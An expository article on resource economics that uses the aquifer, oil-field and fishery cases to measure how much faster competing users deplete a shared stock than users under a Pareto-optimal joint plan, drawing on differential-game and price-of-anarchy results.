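# Over-extraction of shared resources: measuring the gap between Nash and Pareto-optimal depletion

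## What does it mean to extract too much from a shared resource?

Over-extraction of a shared resource happens when several users draw on one stock, such as an aquifer, an oil field or a fishery, and deplete it faster than is best for them as a group. Economists have written about the problem since the 1950s. They began to analyse resources with dynamic games around 1975 to 1980, according to the survey *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources* (Long, 2010). Dynamic games are mathematical models in which several people make decisions over time, and each person's decisions change the conditions the others face. These models usually predict that users who decide separately extract faster than users who follow a joint plan.

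Measuring how much faster users deplete a resource when they decide separately requires knowing the speed of depletion both under separate decisions and under a joint plan. Solving the game gives the first speed. The second is harder to determine because users who differ from one another can choose among many joint plans that waste nothing, and some of those plans deplete the resource sooner than others.

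### Two farmers over one aquifer

Suppose an orchard owner and a vegetable grower farm above the same aquifer. It holds 120 units of water, rain does not refill it, and both farmers will work for two more seasons. The orchard is young, so a unit of water earns its owner 1 (say, a thousand dollars) this season and 1.5 next season, after discounting for the wait. The same unit earns the vegetable grower 1 this season and only 0.5 next season. Their wells are identical, and when both pump at full capacity, each brings up half of the available water.

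If the orchard owner had the aquifer to herself, she would leave all the water until next season, when each unit would be worth 1.5 to her instead of 1. But next season is the last, so neither farmer will have any reason to hold back then, and the two wells will split what remains. She would get back only half of each unit she saves, worth 0.75 to her, so she pumps now. The vegetable grower never wanted to wait. Both farmers pump at full capacity, taking 60 units each, and the aquifer is empty after one season.

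The orchard owner pumps early because saving is a bad investment when a neighbour collects half of the return, not because either of them is short-sighted or misinformed. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, found the same reasoning in a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon by two US government biologists. They wrote that any fish a canner spared for spawning "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans." The same reasoning applies to oil and gas, because they can seep from under one owner's land to another's.

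The share of the savings that goes to the neighbours depends on the ground. Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz (2025), in *Climate Maladaptation and the Commons*, a study of irrigation in India, write this share as θ, a number between 0 and 1. In the two-farmer example, θ is one half. Each farmer counts only the fraction 1 − θ of his pumping's effect on the future water table. A working well lowers the water table around it in a cone of depression. Where water moves easily through the rock, the cone is wide, more farms lie inside it, and θ is higher. As θ falls towards zero, the farmer's own best choice approaches the choice a planner would make for everybody.

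That example assumes that a litre drawn at one end of the aquifer lowers the level everywhere at once, but real groundwater moves slowly. Pfeiffer and Lin (2009), in *Groundwater Pumping and Spatial Externalities in Agriculture*, give each farm its own patch of stock and let water flow between patches at a rate that depends on the difference in water level, the distance and the rock. A farmer who leaves more water under his land raises the level there, so more of it flows away. In their equations, if 5 percent of any extra stored water drains to the neighbours each year, the farmer treats the future as if his interest rate were 5 percentage points higher. A single owner of all the patches would also count the water that arrives next door, and would pump less in total. Pfeiffer and Lin distinguish this loss from a second one, caused by lifting costs. When one farmer lowers the water table,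 the others pay for the extra energy needed to raise their water from further down.

### Open access and common property

Economists first worked out the problem for fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fishing reflected the fact that the resources of the sea yield no economic rent. Rent is the revenue left after all the costs of fishing, including what the crew and the boat could have earned elsewhere. On a rich ground the first boats earn a rent, which attracts more boats. A skipper deciding whether to join considers what he would catch but ignores how much he would reduce everyone else's catch. Boats therefore keep coming until the average boat only just covers its costs and no rent is left.

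In "Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons", a section of his 1968 *Science* article, the ecologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin puts at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and everyone else does the same. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. His article made the idea famous, but Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that the theory is usually credited to Gordon and to Anthony Scott, who extended Gordon's analysis in 1955, and that Hardin mentions neither.

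The two accounts describe different harms. Hardin's herdsmen destroy the pasture, while Gordon's fishermen waste the fishery's value by sending out too many boats, which they can do even while plenty of fish remain. Karpoff thinks Hardin also got the cause wrong. Hardin blamed freedom and population growth in a limited world, whereas Gordon blamed the lack of any exclusive right to the fish.

Both stories assume that anybody may use the resource, which economists call open access. Open access is easily confused with common property, and Gordon's own title encourages this. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that common property is not "everybody's property", because the word property has no meaning unless somebody can exclude outsiders. On the old grazing commons of Europe, only certain villagers could graze animals,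 and they all had to start and stop on the same dates. Where overgrazing threatened, each villager also had a quota, for instance one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. Some of these commons survived into the 1970s, which is evidence against ruin being the normal outcome.

Game theorists usually assume a closed membership without the village rules. They define a common-property resource as a stock that a fixed group of users may all draw on, where what one user takes is lost to the others. They then study whether the users restrain themselves.

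The loss from over-extraction depends heavily on the size of the group. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, recall an older result about a pasture with a fixed number of herdsmen. Each earns some rent, but less than he would under cooperation. As the group grows, each man's herd shrinks but the total herd expands, and the rent approaches zero. In the simplest version, where the return per animal falls in a straight line as the total herd grows, N identical herdsmen who decide separately earn 4N/(N + 1)² of the largest rent they could have earned together. Two herdsmen keep a third more animals than would maximize their joint rent, and still earn 89 percent of that maximum. Ten earn 33 percent, and a hundred earn 4 percent. Gordon's fishery, which earns no rent, is the limiting case of a very large group. A handful of oil companies sharing a field are a small group,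 so it would be a mistake to assume that they lose as much as an open fishery does.

### The parts of a differential game

The pasture calculation has no time in it, and the two farmers have only two seasons. Owners of an oil field make decisions continuously, for decades, while the field runs down. A differential game is a game in continuous time in which the players' actions change a shared state. De Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, describes the method as a combination of game theory and optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing the best path over time. Simone Clemhout and Henry Wan, two economists who applied it to petroleum reserves and fisheries in the 1980s, build such a game from four parts:

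- The state, which contains everything about the present that matters for the future. For a shared resource this is the stock, x: the barrels, litres or tonnes that remain.
- The horizon, which is the period over which the game runs. It may have no end, or it may end when the stock runs out.
- The players, each with a set of possible moves, a set of strategies and a payoff. A move is a rate of extraction, c, which cannot be negative.
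- The state equation, which gives the change in the stock. With two users it is dx/dt = f(x) − c₁ − c₂, where f(x) is natural growth. Oil does not regrow, so for an oil reserve f(x) is zero.

A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's move in every situation that could arise. An example is "extract 5 percent of the remaining stock per year," whereas "extract a million barrels today" is only a move. Players choose their strategies at the start, and the state equation then determines how the stock develops.

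A player's payoff is the total utility, or satisfaction, he gets from extraction over the whole horizon, with utility at time t weighted by e⁻ʳᵗ. The discount rate, r, is higher for more impatient players, who give less weight to later utility. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, utility 14 years away counts for about half as much as utility today. At 10 percent, utility loses half its weight in about 7 years.

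To predict which strategies the players will choose, we can look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can raise his own payoff by changing his strategy while the others keep theirs. The two farmers who run their wells at full capacity are in a Nash equilibrium, since either would be worse off if he alone slowed down.

Most of the recent work on shared resources uses a stricter version, the Markov-perfect Nash equilibrium, which some authors call a feedback equilibrium. Each player's strategy depends only on the current stock, and the strategies must be best replies to one another from every stock level, including levels that the players never expected to reach. *Perfect* refers to this last condition. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) gives the practical reason for it: if somebody departs from his strategy,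 on purpose or by mistake, the same strategies are still an equilibrium from wherever the stock ends up. The farmers pass this test. However much water the first season leaves, pumping all of it is each farmer's best reply in the second. (Players who commit themselves at the start to a timetable of extraction are in a different situation, and they may behave quite differently.)

### Too much compared with what?

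An equilibrium is a prediction of how much users will extract. Calling that amount excessive requires a benchmark, and the physical state of the resource does not provide one. Any use of an oil reserve depletes it, and leaving the oil in the ground forever helps none of the owners. Even a stock that regrows may be worth running down. Dasgupta and colleagues note that if a resource's growth rate is below its users' discount rate even when the stock is small, the users do best as a group to deplete it.

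Economists usually define the benchmark for over-extraction by the users' own payoffs. A feasible plan is Pareto optimal if no other feasible plan would make one user better off without making another worse off. Any other outcome is wasteful in the sense that at least one user could gain without anyone losing. *Joint Exploitation of a Productive Asset* cites two early game-theoretic studies, by Lancaster in 1973 and by Levhari and Mirman in 1980, that each found a Nash equilibrium that was not Pareto optimal. Users in such models cannot make binding commitments about how much they will take.

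The farmers' equilibrium also fails it. Suppose they could sign a contract that sets how much water each of them gets and when. The vegetable grower would take his whole share this season and the orchard owner would take hers next season, because that is when the water earns each of them the most. The table compares the equilibrium with two such contracts, the 55/65 plan and the 45/75 plan, where the first number is the orchard owner's share in units and the second is the vegetable grower's.

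| Outcome | Orchard owner's payoff | Vegetable grower's payoff | Water pumped in the first season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 55/65 plan | 82.5 | 65 | 65 |
| 45/75 plan | 67.5 | 75 | 75 |

Both farmers are better off under either plan than in the equilibrium. Both plans are also Pareto optimal. Each farmer gets all their water in the season when they value it most, so giving one farmer more means taking water from the other. But the plans empty the aquifer at different speeds. In equilibrium, the farmers pump 85 percent too much in the first season compared with the 55/65 plan, and 60 percent too much compared with the 45/75 plan. Both figures are correct, and the definition of a Pareto optimum gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

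These two plans are among many Pareto optima. Any contract that gives the orchard owner between 40 and 60 units is a Pareto optimum that leaves neither farmer worse off than in the equilibrium, and first-season pumping under these contracts ranges from 60 to 80 units. The range is wider if one farmer is allowed to lose. For example, giving all 120 units to the vegetable grower is also a Pareto optimum, and he would pump the aquifer dry in the first season, as happens in the equilibrium. The orchard owner would be very unlikely to accept this contract, but measured against it, the farmers do not over-extract at all.

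The spread comes from the difference between the farmers. If both earned 1.5 from water next season, every Pareto optimum would leave the whole aquifer until then. They could still disagree over shares, but the size of the over-extraction would no longer depend on what they agreed. The spread also depends on what the contract may contain. In the table, the farmers can divide water but cannot pay each other. With unlimited payments, the orchard owner would buy her neighbour's water, because it is worth more in her orchard than in his fields, and every Pareto optimum would again leave all the water for the second season.

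## How fast do identical users drain a shared reserve?

When all users of a reserve have the same discount rate and the same utility function, of the standard kind used below, every Pareto-optimal plan depletes the reserve at the same speed. Over-extraction therefore has a single size, which we can find with a short calculation.

Clemhout and Wan made the calculation possible by choosing games with simple solutions. In *Dynamic common property resources and environmental problems* (1985), they solved a class of games with random shocks in which each user's equilibrium harvest stays proportional to the stock. Their 1985 petroleum example has the same property but no random shocks. They returned to the problem in *On games of cake-eating* (1989). An oil reserve resembles a cake because it does not grow back, so users can only decide how much each of them takes and when.

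### Solving the game with logarithmic utility

Suppose N identical users share a stock x, which falls by the sum of what they extract. Extraction costs nothing, and each user consumes what he takes, so there is no market or price. A user who extracts at rate c gets utility ln c, so doubling his consumption adds the same amount to his utility however much he was consuming before. Each user discounts future utility at rate r.

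To find an equilibrium, start with one user and suppose that each of the others extracts kx, a fixed fraction k of whatever remains. Let V(x) be the highest payoff that this user can get when the stock is x. His best choice satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard condition for an optimal decision in continuous time:

rV(x) = max over c of { ln c − V′(x) · [c + (N − 1)kx] }

V(x) is what access to the reserve is worth to the user. An asset worth V has to yield rV per unit of time to someone who discounts at rate r. The right-hand side is that yield, the utility of his current extraction minus the value he loses as the stock shrinks. The stock shrinks by his extraction, c, and by his rivals' extraction, (N − 1)kx.

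A sensible guess is V(x) = A ln x + B, where A and B are constants. If everybody extracts a fixed fraction of the stock, doubling the stock doubles each user's consumption at every moment from now on. This adds ln 2 to their utility at each moment, for a discounted total of (ln 2)/r, so A should be 1/r.

Under this guess an extra barrel in the ground is worth V′(x) = A/x. The user should extract until the last barrel gives him exactly that much utility. The marginal utility of consumption is 1/c, so 1/c = A/x, and therefore c = x/A. Putting this back into the equation gives

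rA ln x + rB = ln x − ln A − 1 − A(N − 1)k

The two sides must be equal for every x, so the terms in ln x must match. That requires A = 1/r, so the user extracts c = rx.

His rivals' extraction, k, appears only in the constant B, so it makes him worse off but does not change what he does. He extracts the fraction r of the remaining stock regardless of how many rivals he has or how much they extract. Every other user reasons the same way, so k = r. Since rx is the best reply at every stock level x, these strategies form a Markov-perfect Nash equilibrium.

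The depletion rate is total extraction per unit of time divided by the current stock. In equilibrium it is Nr. Now suppose the users plan jointly and agree on fixed shares of each year's output. A user with half the output has utility equal to the logarithm of half the total, which is the logarithm of the total minus a constant. The shares therefore do not affect the best timing, so the group faces the same problem as a single owner, who extracts rx. The depletion rate is r under every Pareto-optimal plan, including plans that give one user nearly everything.

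Suppose two firms share an oil field of 100 million barrels, with a discount rate of 5 percent a year. In equilibrium, each firm initially extracts 5 million barrels a year, so the field loses 10 million a year. Under a joint plan, it would initially lose 5 million a year. After ten years, 37 million barrels remain in equilibrium, compared with 61 million under the plan.

Total extraction is 100 million barrels in both cases, so the firms over-extract only by extracting too early. After about 14 years, annual output is 2.5 million barrels on both paths, with 25 million barrels remaining in equilibrium and 50 million under the joint plan. From then on, the plan produces more. Because the ratio of annual outputs changes from year to year, the extraction ratio is instead defined as the equilibrium depletion rate divided by the benchmark's depletion rate, both at the initial stock. It is 2 here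 and N with N users.

### Other utility functions

Logarithmic utility is a special case of c^(1−σ)/(1 − σ), where σ, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If consumption doubles, marginal utility falls by half when σ = 1, by three quarters when σ = 2, and by about 40 percent when σ = 0.75. The higher a user's σ, the more they prefer steady consumption to consuming a lot at first and little later.

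The same steps solve the general game. The guess becomes V(x) = A x^(1−σ)/(1 − σ), and the user again extracts a fixed fraction of the stock. This time the fraction depends on his rivals. If their combined extraction depletes the stock at rate m, his best reply is to extract the fraction

[r + (1 − σ)m] / σ

With N identical users, m is N − 1 times the fraction that each of them takes. Solving for that fraction gives an equilibrium in which each user extracts

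c = rx / [1 − N(1 − σ)]

and the group's depletion rate is N times the coefficient on x. Setting N = 1 gives the single owner's rate, r/σ, which is also the rate for any joint plan. De-Paz, Marín-Solano and Navas (2012), in *Time-Consistent Equilibria in Common Access Resource Games with Asymmetric Players*, reached the same rate from a more general model. When their users have equal discount rates, equal weights and a resource that does not regrow, each one extracts the fraction r/(Nσ). Unequal weights would change the shares and leave the total alone.

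Dividing the equilibrium rate by the joint rate gives the extraction ratio:

Nσ / [1 − N(1 − σ)]

The table shows it for two users with a discount rate of 5 percent a year.

| σ | Each user's extraction in equilibrium (% of stock per year) | Group's depletion rate in equilibrium | Depletion rate under a joint plan | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
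| 2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4/3 |

The discount rate does not appear in the formula for the ratio. Users who discount at 1 percent deplete the reserve much more slowly than users who discount at 10 percent, but so does their joint plan, and both groups over-extract by the same factor. Patience conserves the resource without narrowing the proportional gap. (The ratio compares speeds only. A ratio of 3 does not mean that the users lose two thirds of their possible payoff.)

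The equilibrium formula also applies to some users who do not consume the resource directly. Long describes a game he and Katayama analysed, in which n people extract from a common stock and combine the resource with their own capital to produce goods. The resource enters production with the exponent 1 − β, so β measures how quickly extra units become less productive. In a special case they could solve, each person extracts the fraction r/[1 − n(1 − β)] of the stock, which is the cake-eating formula with β in place of σ.

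### A savings account that loses money

Each user's rivals take part of whatever he leaves in the ground. If they remove a fraction m of the stock each year, what he leaves shrinks at the rate m, like money in an account that pays negative interest.

The negative return has two opposing effects on a user. It makes saving less rewarding, which is a reason to extract more now. It also leaves him poorer than a single owner would be, because his rivals will take part of the stock, and this is a reason to extract less now so that his own consumption lasts. At σ = 1 (logarithmic utility), these effects cancel, so rivals do not change a user's behaviour. Below 1, the first effect is stronger and he extracts faster. At σ = 0.75, he raises his extraction rate by a third of a percentage point for every percentage point by which his rivals increase their depletion rate.

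At σ = 2, a user cuts his own extraction by half a point for each point that the others add. Such users still over-extract. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a single owner would take 2.5 percent of the stock a year, while two rivals take 1.7 percent each and 3.3 percent together. Each rival takes less than the single owner would, but not by enough to offset what the other takes.

Adding the rivals' rate m to the user's own best-reply rate gives a total extraction rate of (r + m)/σ, the same rate a single owner with discount rate r + m would choose. The leak to the neighbours in Pfeiffer and Lin's groundwater model had the same effect, but the rock determined its size, whereas here the other users choose it. Dividing the total by the joint rate, r/σ, gives an extraction ratio of 1 + m/r. With σ = 0.75 and a discount rate of 5 percent, each user faces a rival who removes 10 percent of the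 stock a year, so the ratio is 1 + 10/5, or 3.

### When the equilibrium disappears

If σ is below 1, each user extracts faster when the others do, which gives the others a reason to speed up again. Whether this process settles down depends on σ and the number of users.

With two users, a 5 percent discount rate and σ = 0.75, a user who expected no competition would extract 6.7 percent a year. The best reply to that rate is 8.9 percent, the best reply to 8.9 percent is 9.6 percent, and further replies converge on 10 percent, the equilibrium in the table. At σ = 0.55, the equilibrium is 50 percent each and the extraction ratio is 11. At σ = 0.51, the ratio is 51, and the two users together would halve the reserve about every seven weeks. At σ = 0.5, each user wants to extract 10 percentage points more than the other, so no pair of extraction rates can satisfy both.

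In general, the replies converge only if σ is greater than (N − 1)/N. Mitra and Sorger (2015) report in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players* that Clemhout and Wan's 1989 paper gives the same condition for an equilibrium to exist. As σ falls towards this threshold, the denominator 1 − N(1 − σ) shrinks to zero and the ratio grows without limit. Below the threshold, the denominator is negative and the formula gives a negative extraction rate. This is impossible, so there is no equilibrium in which each user extracts a fixed fraction of the stock.

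The breakdown depends on users being able to extract as fast as they like. Suppose instead that each user's pumps have a maximum rate and that everybody runs them at full capacity until the reserve is empty. A user who left a barrel in the ground would make the reserve last slightly longer, but he would get back only 1/N of that barrel during the extra time.

A user who saves a barrel gives up the last barrel he would consume now, which is worth his marginal utility. He gains a little more time at full consumption, which is worth his average utility per barrel. For this family of utility functions with σ below 1, the average is 1/(1 − σ) times the marginal. Because all N users share the saved barrel, he gets back 1/[N(1 − σ)] units of utility for each unit he gives up, less whatever discounting removes. When σ is below (N − 1)/N, that is less than one unit, so he never gains by saving, and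 everyone pumping at full capacity is an equilibrium from every stock level.

The two farmers in the earlier example were in this position because their payoffs were proportional to the water they pumped. This corresponds to σ = 0, which is below the threshold of one half for two users. In such cases an equilibrium and a gap still exist, but the size of the gap depends on how large the pumps are.

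### How much the number of users matters

The existence condition also limits the size of the group. For σ = 0.75, the extraction ratio is 3 with two users and 9 with three. With four users, σ is at the threshold and no equilibrium exists. For logarithmic utility, an equilibrium always exists, and the ratio equals the number of users, so it has no upper limit.

When σ is above 1, the ratio levels off as the number of users grows. At σ = 2 it is 1.33 for two users, 1.82 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred, and it never reaches 2. In the pasture model, where nothing made a herdsman hold back for the sake of his own later consumption, moving from two herdsmen to a hundred wiped out almost all of the rent. Oil users with σ = 2 strongly want to avoid running short, and each of them cuts back as the group grows. A large group therefore need not deplete a reserve much faster than a small one. But this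 prediction depends heavily on σ, which describes people's preferences and is harder to observe than the number of wells.

The answer also depends on the equilibrium that the users play. The calculation assumed that extraction is proportional to the stock, which is possible only in some games. Gaudet and Lohoues (2005) derived the conditions for this in *On Limits to the Use of Linear Markov Strategies*. For a given benefit function, only certain natural growth functions are compatible with such an equilibrium, and vice versa.

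A game with a proportional equilibrium may also have other equilibria. Long reports that a closely related game, with power utility functions and unequal discount rates, has exactly one proportional equilibrium but in general a continuum of equilibria in which extraction is not proportional to the stock. In another of his examples, farmers use up the effectiveness of a pesticide, which becomes useless in finite time in the non-proportional equilibria. By contrast, the reserve in Clemhout and Wan's proportional equilibrium shrinks forever without running out. The extraction ratio above therefore measures the gap for one well-behaved equilibrium. Researchers still rely on such equilibria. For example, *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* compares a planner's extraction rule with a symmetric Markov equilibrium, though it reports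 the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio.

### Taking turns by the year

Mitra and Sorger studied almost the same game, but in separate periods, with all users choosing at once how much to take in each period. Their utility functions have σ between 0 and 1, the range in which the continuous-time equilibrium can break down. A discount factor ρ, the weight a user puts on utility one period later, replaces the discount rate. With yearly periods, ρ = 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5 percent.

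Suppose each of the N users takes the fraction A of the stock in every period. A user who leaves one barrel will find only 1 − (N − 1)A of it at the start of the next round of choices, because his rivals take the rest. This is the negative return again. He has no reason to change his plan if the marginal utility of a barrel now equals the discounted marginal utility of what is left of it later. Since the stock and each user's consumption both shrink by the factor 1 − NA from one period to the next, the condition becomes

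(1 − NA)^σ = ρ[1 − (N − 1)A]

A solution always exists when users discount the future. If A is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is ρ, which is smaller. If A is 1/N, so that the users empty the reserve at once, the left side is zero and the right side is positive. The two sides must therefore be equal somewhere between these values. Mitra and Sorger proved that this happens only once, so there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium with proportional extraction for every σ below 1, and Clemhout and Wan's threshold disappears. Mitra and Sorger conclude that how time is modelled seems to make a substantial difference.

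The difference arises because users together cannot take more than the whole stock in a single period. Continuous time has no such limit, because users can extract at a rate of 500 percent a year if they do so for only a few weeks. A period also works as a short commitment, since once the users have taken this year's oil, nobody touches the remainder until next year.

Shortening the period shows how much this commitment matters. The table applies the equilibrium condition to two users with σ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95 per year throughout. The continuous-time game has no proportional equilibrium in this case.

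| Length of a period | Share of stock the two users take per period in equilibrium | Share under a joint plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 47.6% | 9.75% | 4.9 |
| One month | 16.9% | 0.85% | 20 |
| One day | 3.3% | 0.028% | 117 |

The users' preferences are the same in every row, but they drain the reserve faster when they can return to it more often. As the period shrinks towards zero, the ratio grows without limit, so the discrete game becomes a continuous one with no equilibrium. At σ = 0.75, above the threshold, the length of the period matters much less. Two users take about 17 percent of the stock in the first year if they choose once a year, and 18.5 percent if they choose continuously.

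So the choice between the two kinds of model matters fairly little when σ is well above (N − 1)/N. Below that level, a measured gap means little unless the model's period matches a real one, such as a fishing season or an annual allocation of water. Clemhout and Wan preferred continuous time for another reason. In a period model, what one user can take depends on what the others are taking at the same moment. If two users each try to take 60 percent of the stock, the model needs a rule for who gets less. Mitra and Sorger avoid the problem by counting only combinations of strategies that the stock can satisfy, and they note that an earlier study by Sundaram used an ad hoc rationing rule.

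### Users who do not discount at all

Mitra and Sorger were most interested in the case ρ = 1, where utility counts equally whenever it occurs. A single owner with these preferences has no best plan, a result they take from David Gale's 1967 work. Each extra unit consumed in a period adds less utility than the one before, so the owner can always improve on a plan by spreading the stock more thinly over more periods.

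Rivals remove this difficulty. A user who spreads his consumption over centuries leaves nearly all of the stock for others to take, so even a perfectly patient user has a reason to consume now. Mitra and Sorger proved that a symmetric equilibrium with proportional extraction exists without discounting if and only if σ is less than (N − 1)/N. For example, with two users and σ = 1/3, each takes 38 percent of the remaining stock in every period.

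This condition is the reverse of Clemhout and Wan's. Above the threshold, impatience drives the depletion. In the continuous-time model, the equilibrium depletion rate approaches zero as the discount rate does, and no equilibrium rate exists without discounting. Below the threshold, competition depletes the reserve even without impatience, and the length of a period keeps the depletion rate finite.

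An equilibrium can exist even when users put more weight on later periods than on earlier ones, as long as ρ is not too far above 1. The users then have two symmetric equilibria with proportional extraction. For two users with σ = 1/3 and ρ = 1.05, each user takes about 17.5 percent of the stock per period in one and about 31 percent in the other. Mitra and Sorger showed that every user is better off in the equilibrium with slower extraction. The users' preferences do not determine which equilibrium they will play, so even identical users can have more than one equilibrium to compare with a joint plan.

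Mitra and Sorger suggest that economists could drop discounting and treat all generations alike, so that debates about pressing environmental problems need not revolve around the right discount factor. Without discounting, economists can still predict what competing users will do, but they can't measure how far those users over-extract, because the joint plan is the single owner's problem, which then has no solution. For example, the two users with σ = 1/3 together take 76 percent of the stock each period, but there is no optimal rate to divide this by.

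## In what units should the gap be measured?

For two users with logarithmic utility, the extraction ratio is 2, but that number alone does not show how much of the resource will be left in ten years or what the users would give for an agreement. Other measures compare the remaining stocks, the users' payoffs, or the amounts of the resource that would leave the users equally well off. The two oil firms from the earlier example share 100 million barrels, have logarithmic utility and discount at 5 percent a year.

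### Speeds and stocks

The most direct measure for conservation is the difference in remaining stock at a chosen date. For the two firms, this gap is 24 million barrels after ten years, but it depends on the date. It peaks at 25 million barrels after about 14 years and then shrinks, because the field empties on both paths. After 50 years it is only 7.5 million barrels, although the joint plan would by then have left twelve times as much oil.

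The half-life of the stock, the time it takes to fall by half, avoids having to pick a date. When extraction is proportional to the stock, the half-life is ln 2 divided by the depletion rate, which gives about 7 years in equilibrium and 14 under the joint plan. If the firms discounted at 1 percent, the half-lives would be 35 and 69 years, and at 10 percent they would be 3.5 and 7. Dividing one half-life by the other gives the extraction ratio, which is 2 in all three cases, but the number of years matters to anyone who wants oil to be left for the next generation.

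Comparing output at a single date can mislead, because the firms eventually produce less than they would under the joint plan. After 30 years they produce 0.5 million barrels a year instead of 1.1 million, so someone who looked only at output then might conclude that the firms were too cautious. Comparing depletion rates avoids this mistake, because they stay constant over time.

Studies of aquifers that refill often compare steady states, the levels at which the stock eventually settles. In *Groundwater extraction for irrigation purposes*, Chukaeva, de Frutos Cachorro and Marín-Solano (2024) define stock inefficiency as the steady-state stock under cooperation minus the steady-state stock in the Markov-perfect equilibrium. This measure works for their aquifer, which receives a constant recharge, but not for an oil field, where the stock approaches zero with or without cooperation and the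 difference is zero however fast the firms pump.

### Payoff differences

None of these measures shows how much the users lose. To find that, we need their payoffs.

In equilibrium, each of N identical users with logarithmic utility starts by extracting rx₀, where x₀ is the initial stock, and his extraction then falls at the rate Nr. His utility at time t is therefore ln(rx₀) − Nrt. Discounting at rate r turns a constant K into K/r and a term −gt into −g/r², so his payoff is

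[ln(rx₀) − N] / r

Under a joint plan with equal shares, he starts with only rx₀/N, but his extraction falls at the slower rate r. His payoff is

[ln(rx₀) − ln N − 1] / r

The difference between the two is what each user loses from the lack of an agreement:

(N − 1 − ln N) / r

The N − 1 term comes from the slower decline under the joint plan, and the ln N term from its lower initial extraction. For the two firms, the loss is (1 − 0.693)/0.05, or 6.1 each. With five firms, it would be 48 each.

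These are units of utility, which are hard to interpret. For scale, doubling a firm's extraction at every date would add (ln 2)/0.05, or 13.9, so a loss of 6.1 is a little under half of that. But the number depends on how the economist scales the utility function. A firm with utility 10 ln c makes exactly the same choices as a firm with utility ln c, but its loss is 61 instead of 6.1.

The problem goes away when payoffs are in money. The farmers in Chukaeva and colleagues' study maximize the present value of their profits from irrigation. Chukaeva and colleagues call the difference in total profits with and without cooperation the welfare inefficiency, or the gain from cooperation, and it can be compared with the cost of reaching and policing an agreement. However, one farmer can lose even when total profits rise. Chukaeva and colleagues note that intervention may not be justified if the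 gain is slight, or if one of the farmers would not profit from cooperating.

### The price of anarchy

Dividing one payoff by the other seems to avoid the problem of an arbitrary scale, because multiplying utility by 10 doesn't change the ratio. Computer scientists popularized this kind of ratio. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) asked how much performance the internet loses because nobody directs its traffic. They proposed dividing the delay in the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest delay a coordinator could achieve.

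In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's simplest example, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If each tosses a coin to choose a link, neither can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. Half of the time they pick the same link, and it carries a load of 2. Otherwise the busiest link carries 1. The expected maximum load is 1.5, whereas a coordinator would use both links and keep it at 1. They proved that for two identical links, the ratio of the expected maximum load at equilibrium to the optimal maximum load is never above 3/2, however many users there are. They called this the coordination ratio in 1999, but the journal version of the paper, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009), uses the now-standard name, the price of anarchy.

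Başar and Zhu (2011), in *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, extended the price of anarchy to games in continuous time, where it depends on the number of players, the weight on each player's cost, the time horizon and what the players can observe. Papers also differ in which value they use as the numerator. When players receive payoffs instead of paying costs, Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, divide the equilibrium value by the optimal value, so 1 is a perfect score and worse outcomes score lower. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (2020) puts the optimal value in the numerator and finds that the price of anarchy is 2 when all players are of one type and infinite when there are several types.

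The extraction game with σ = 0.75 shows how the calculation goes. If a user's extraction starts at c₀ and shrinks at the rate m, his payoff is

c₀^(1−σ) / {(1 − σ)[r + (1 − σ)m]}

In equilibrium each of two users starts at 10 million barrels a year, and his extraction shrinks at 20 percent a year. With amounts in millions of barrels, his payoff is 4 × 10^0.25/0.10, or 71.1. Under the joint plan he starts at 3.33 million and his extraction shrinks at 6.67 percent, for a payoff of 4 × 3.33^0.25/0.0667, or 81.1. The joint-to-Nash payoff ratio is about 1.14. (In general it is E^σ/N, where E is the extraction ratio, and 3^0.75/2 is indeed 1.14. The strict price of anarchy would use the worst equilibrium of the game, which need not be this one.)

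The users extract three times too fast, yet an agreement would raise their payoffs by only 14 percent. A gain of 14 percent does not imply that over-extraction hardly matters to them.

With logarithmic utility, the ratio of the payoffs depends on the unit in which oil is measured. When oil is measured in millions of barrels, each firm's payoff is −7.8 in equilibrium and −1.7 under the joint plan, a ratio of 0.21. When it is measured in barrels, the payoffs are 268.5 and 274.6, a ratio of 1.02. Changing the unit adds a constant to the logarithm of every quantity, which leaves the difference between the payoffs at 6.1 but can give their ratio almost any value.

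Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, point out that adding a constant to any measure of welfare changes its ratio to the optimum. This applies to power utility too. Economists often subtract 1 from c^(1−σ) before dividing by 1 − σ, so that the function converges to ln c as σ approaches 1. The subtraction doesn't change any user's behaviour, but for the users with σ = 0.75 it lowers both payoffs by 80, to −8.9 and 1.1, which makes the ratio negative.

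Authors who work with these ratios usually assume that costs are positive. Başar and Zhu do so and say that the assumption loses no generality, which is true for the equilibrium but not for the ratio. Adding a constant large enough to make every cost positive leaves everyone's choices unchanged but pulls the ratio towards 1.

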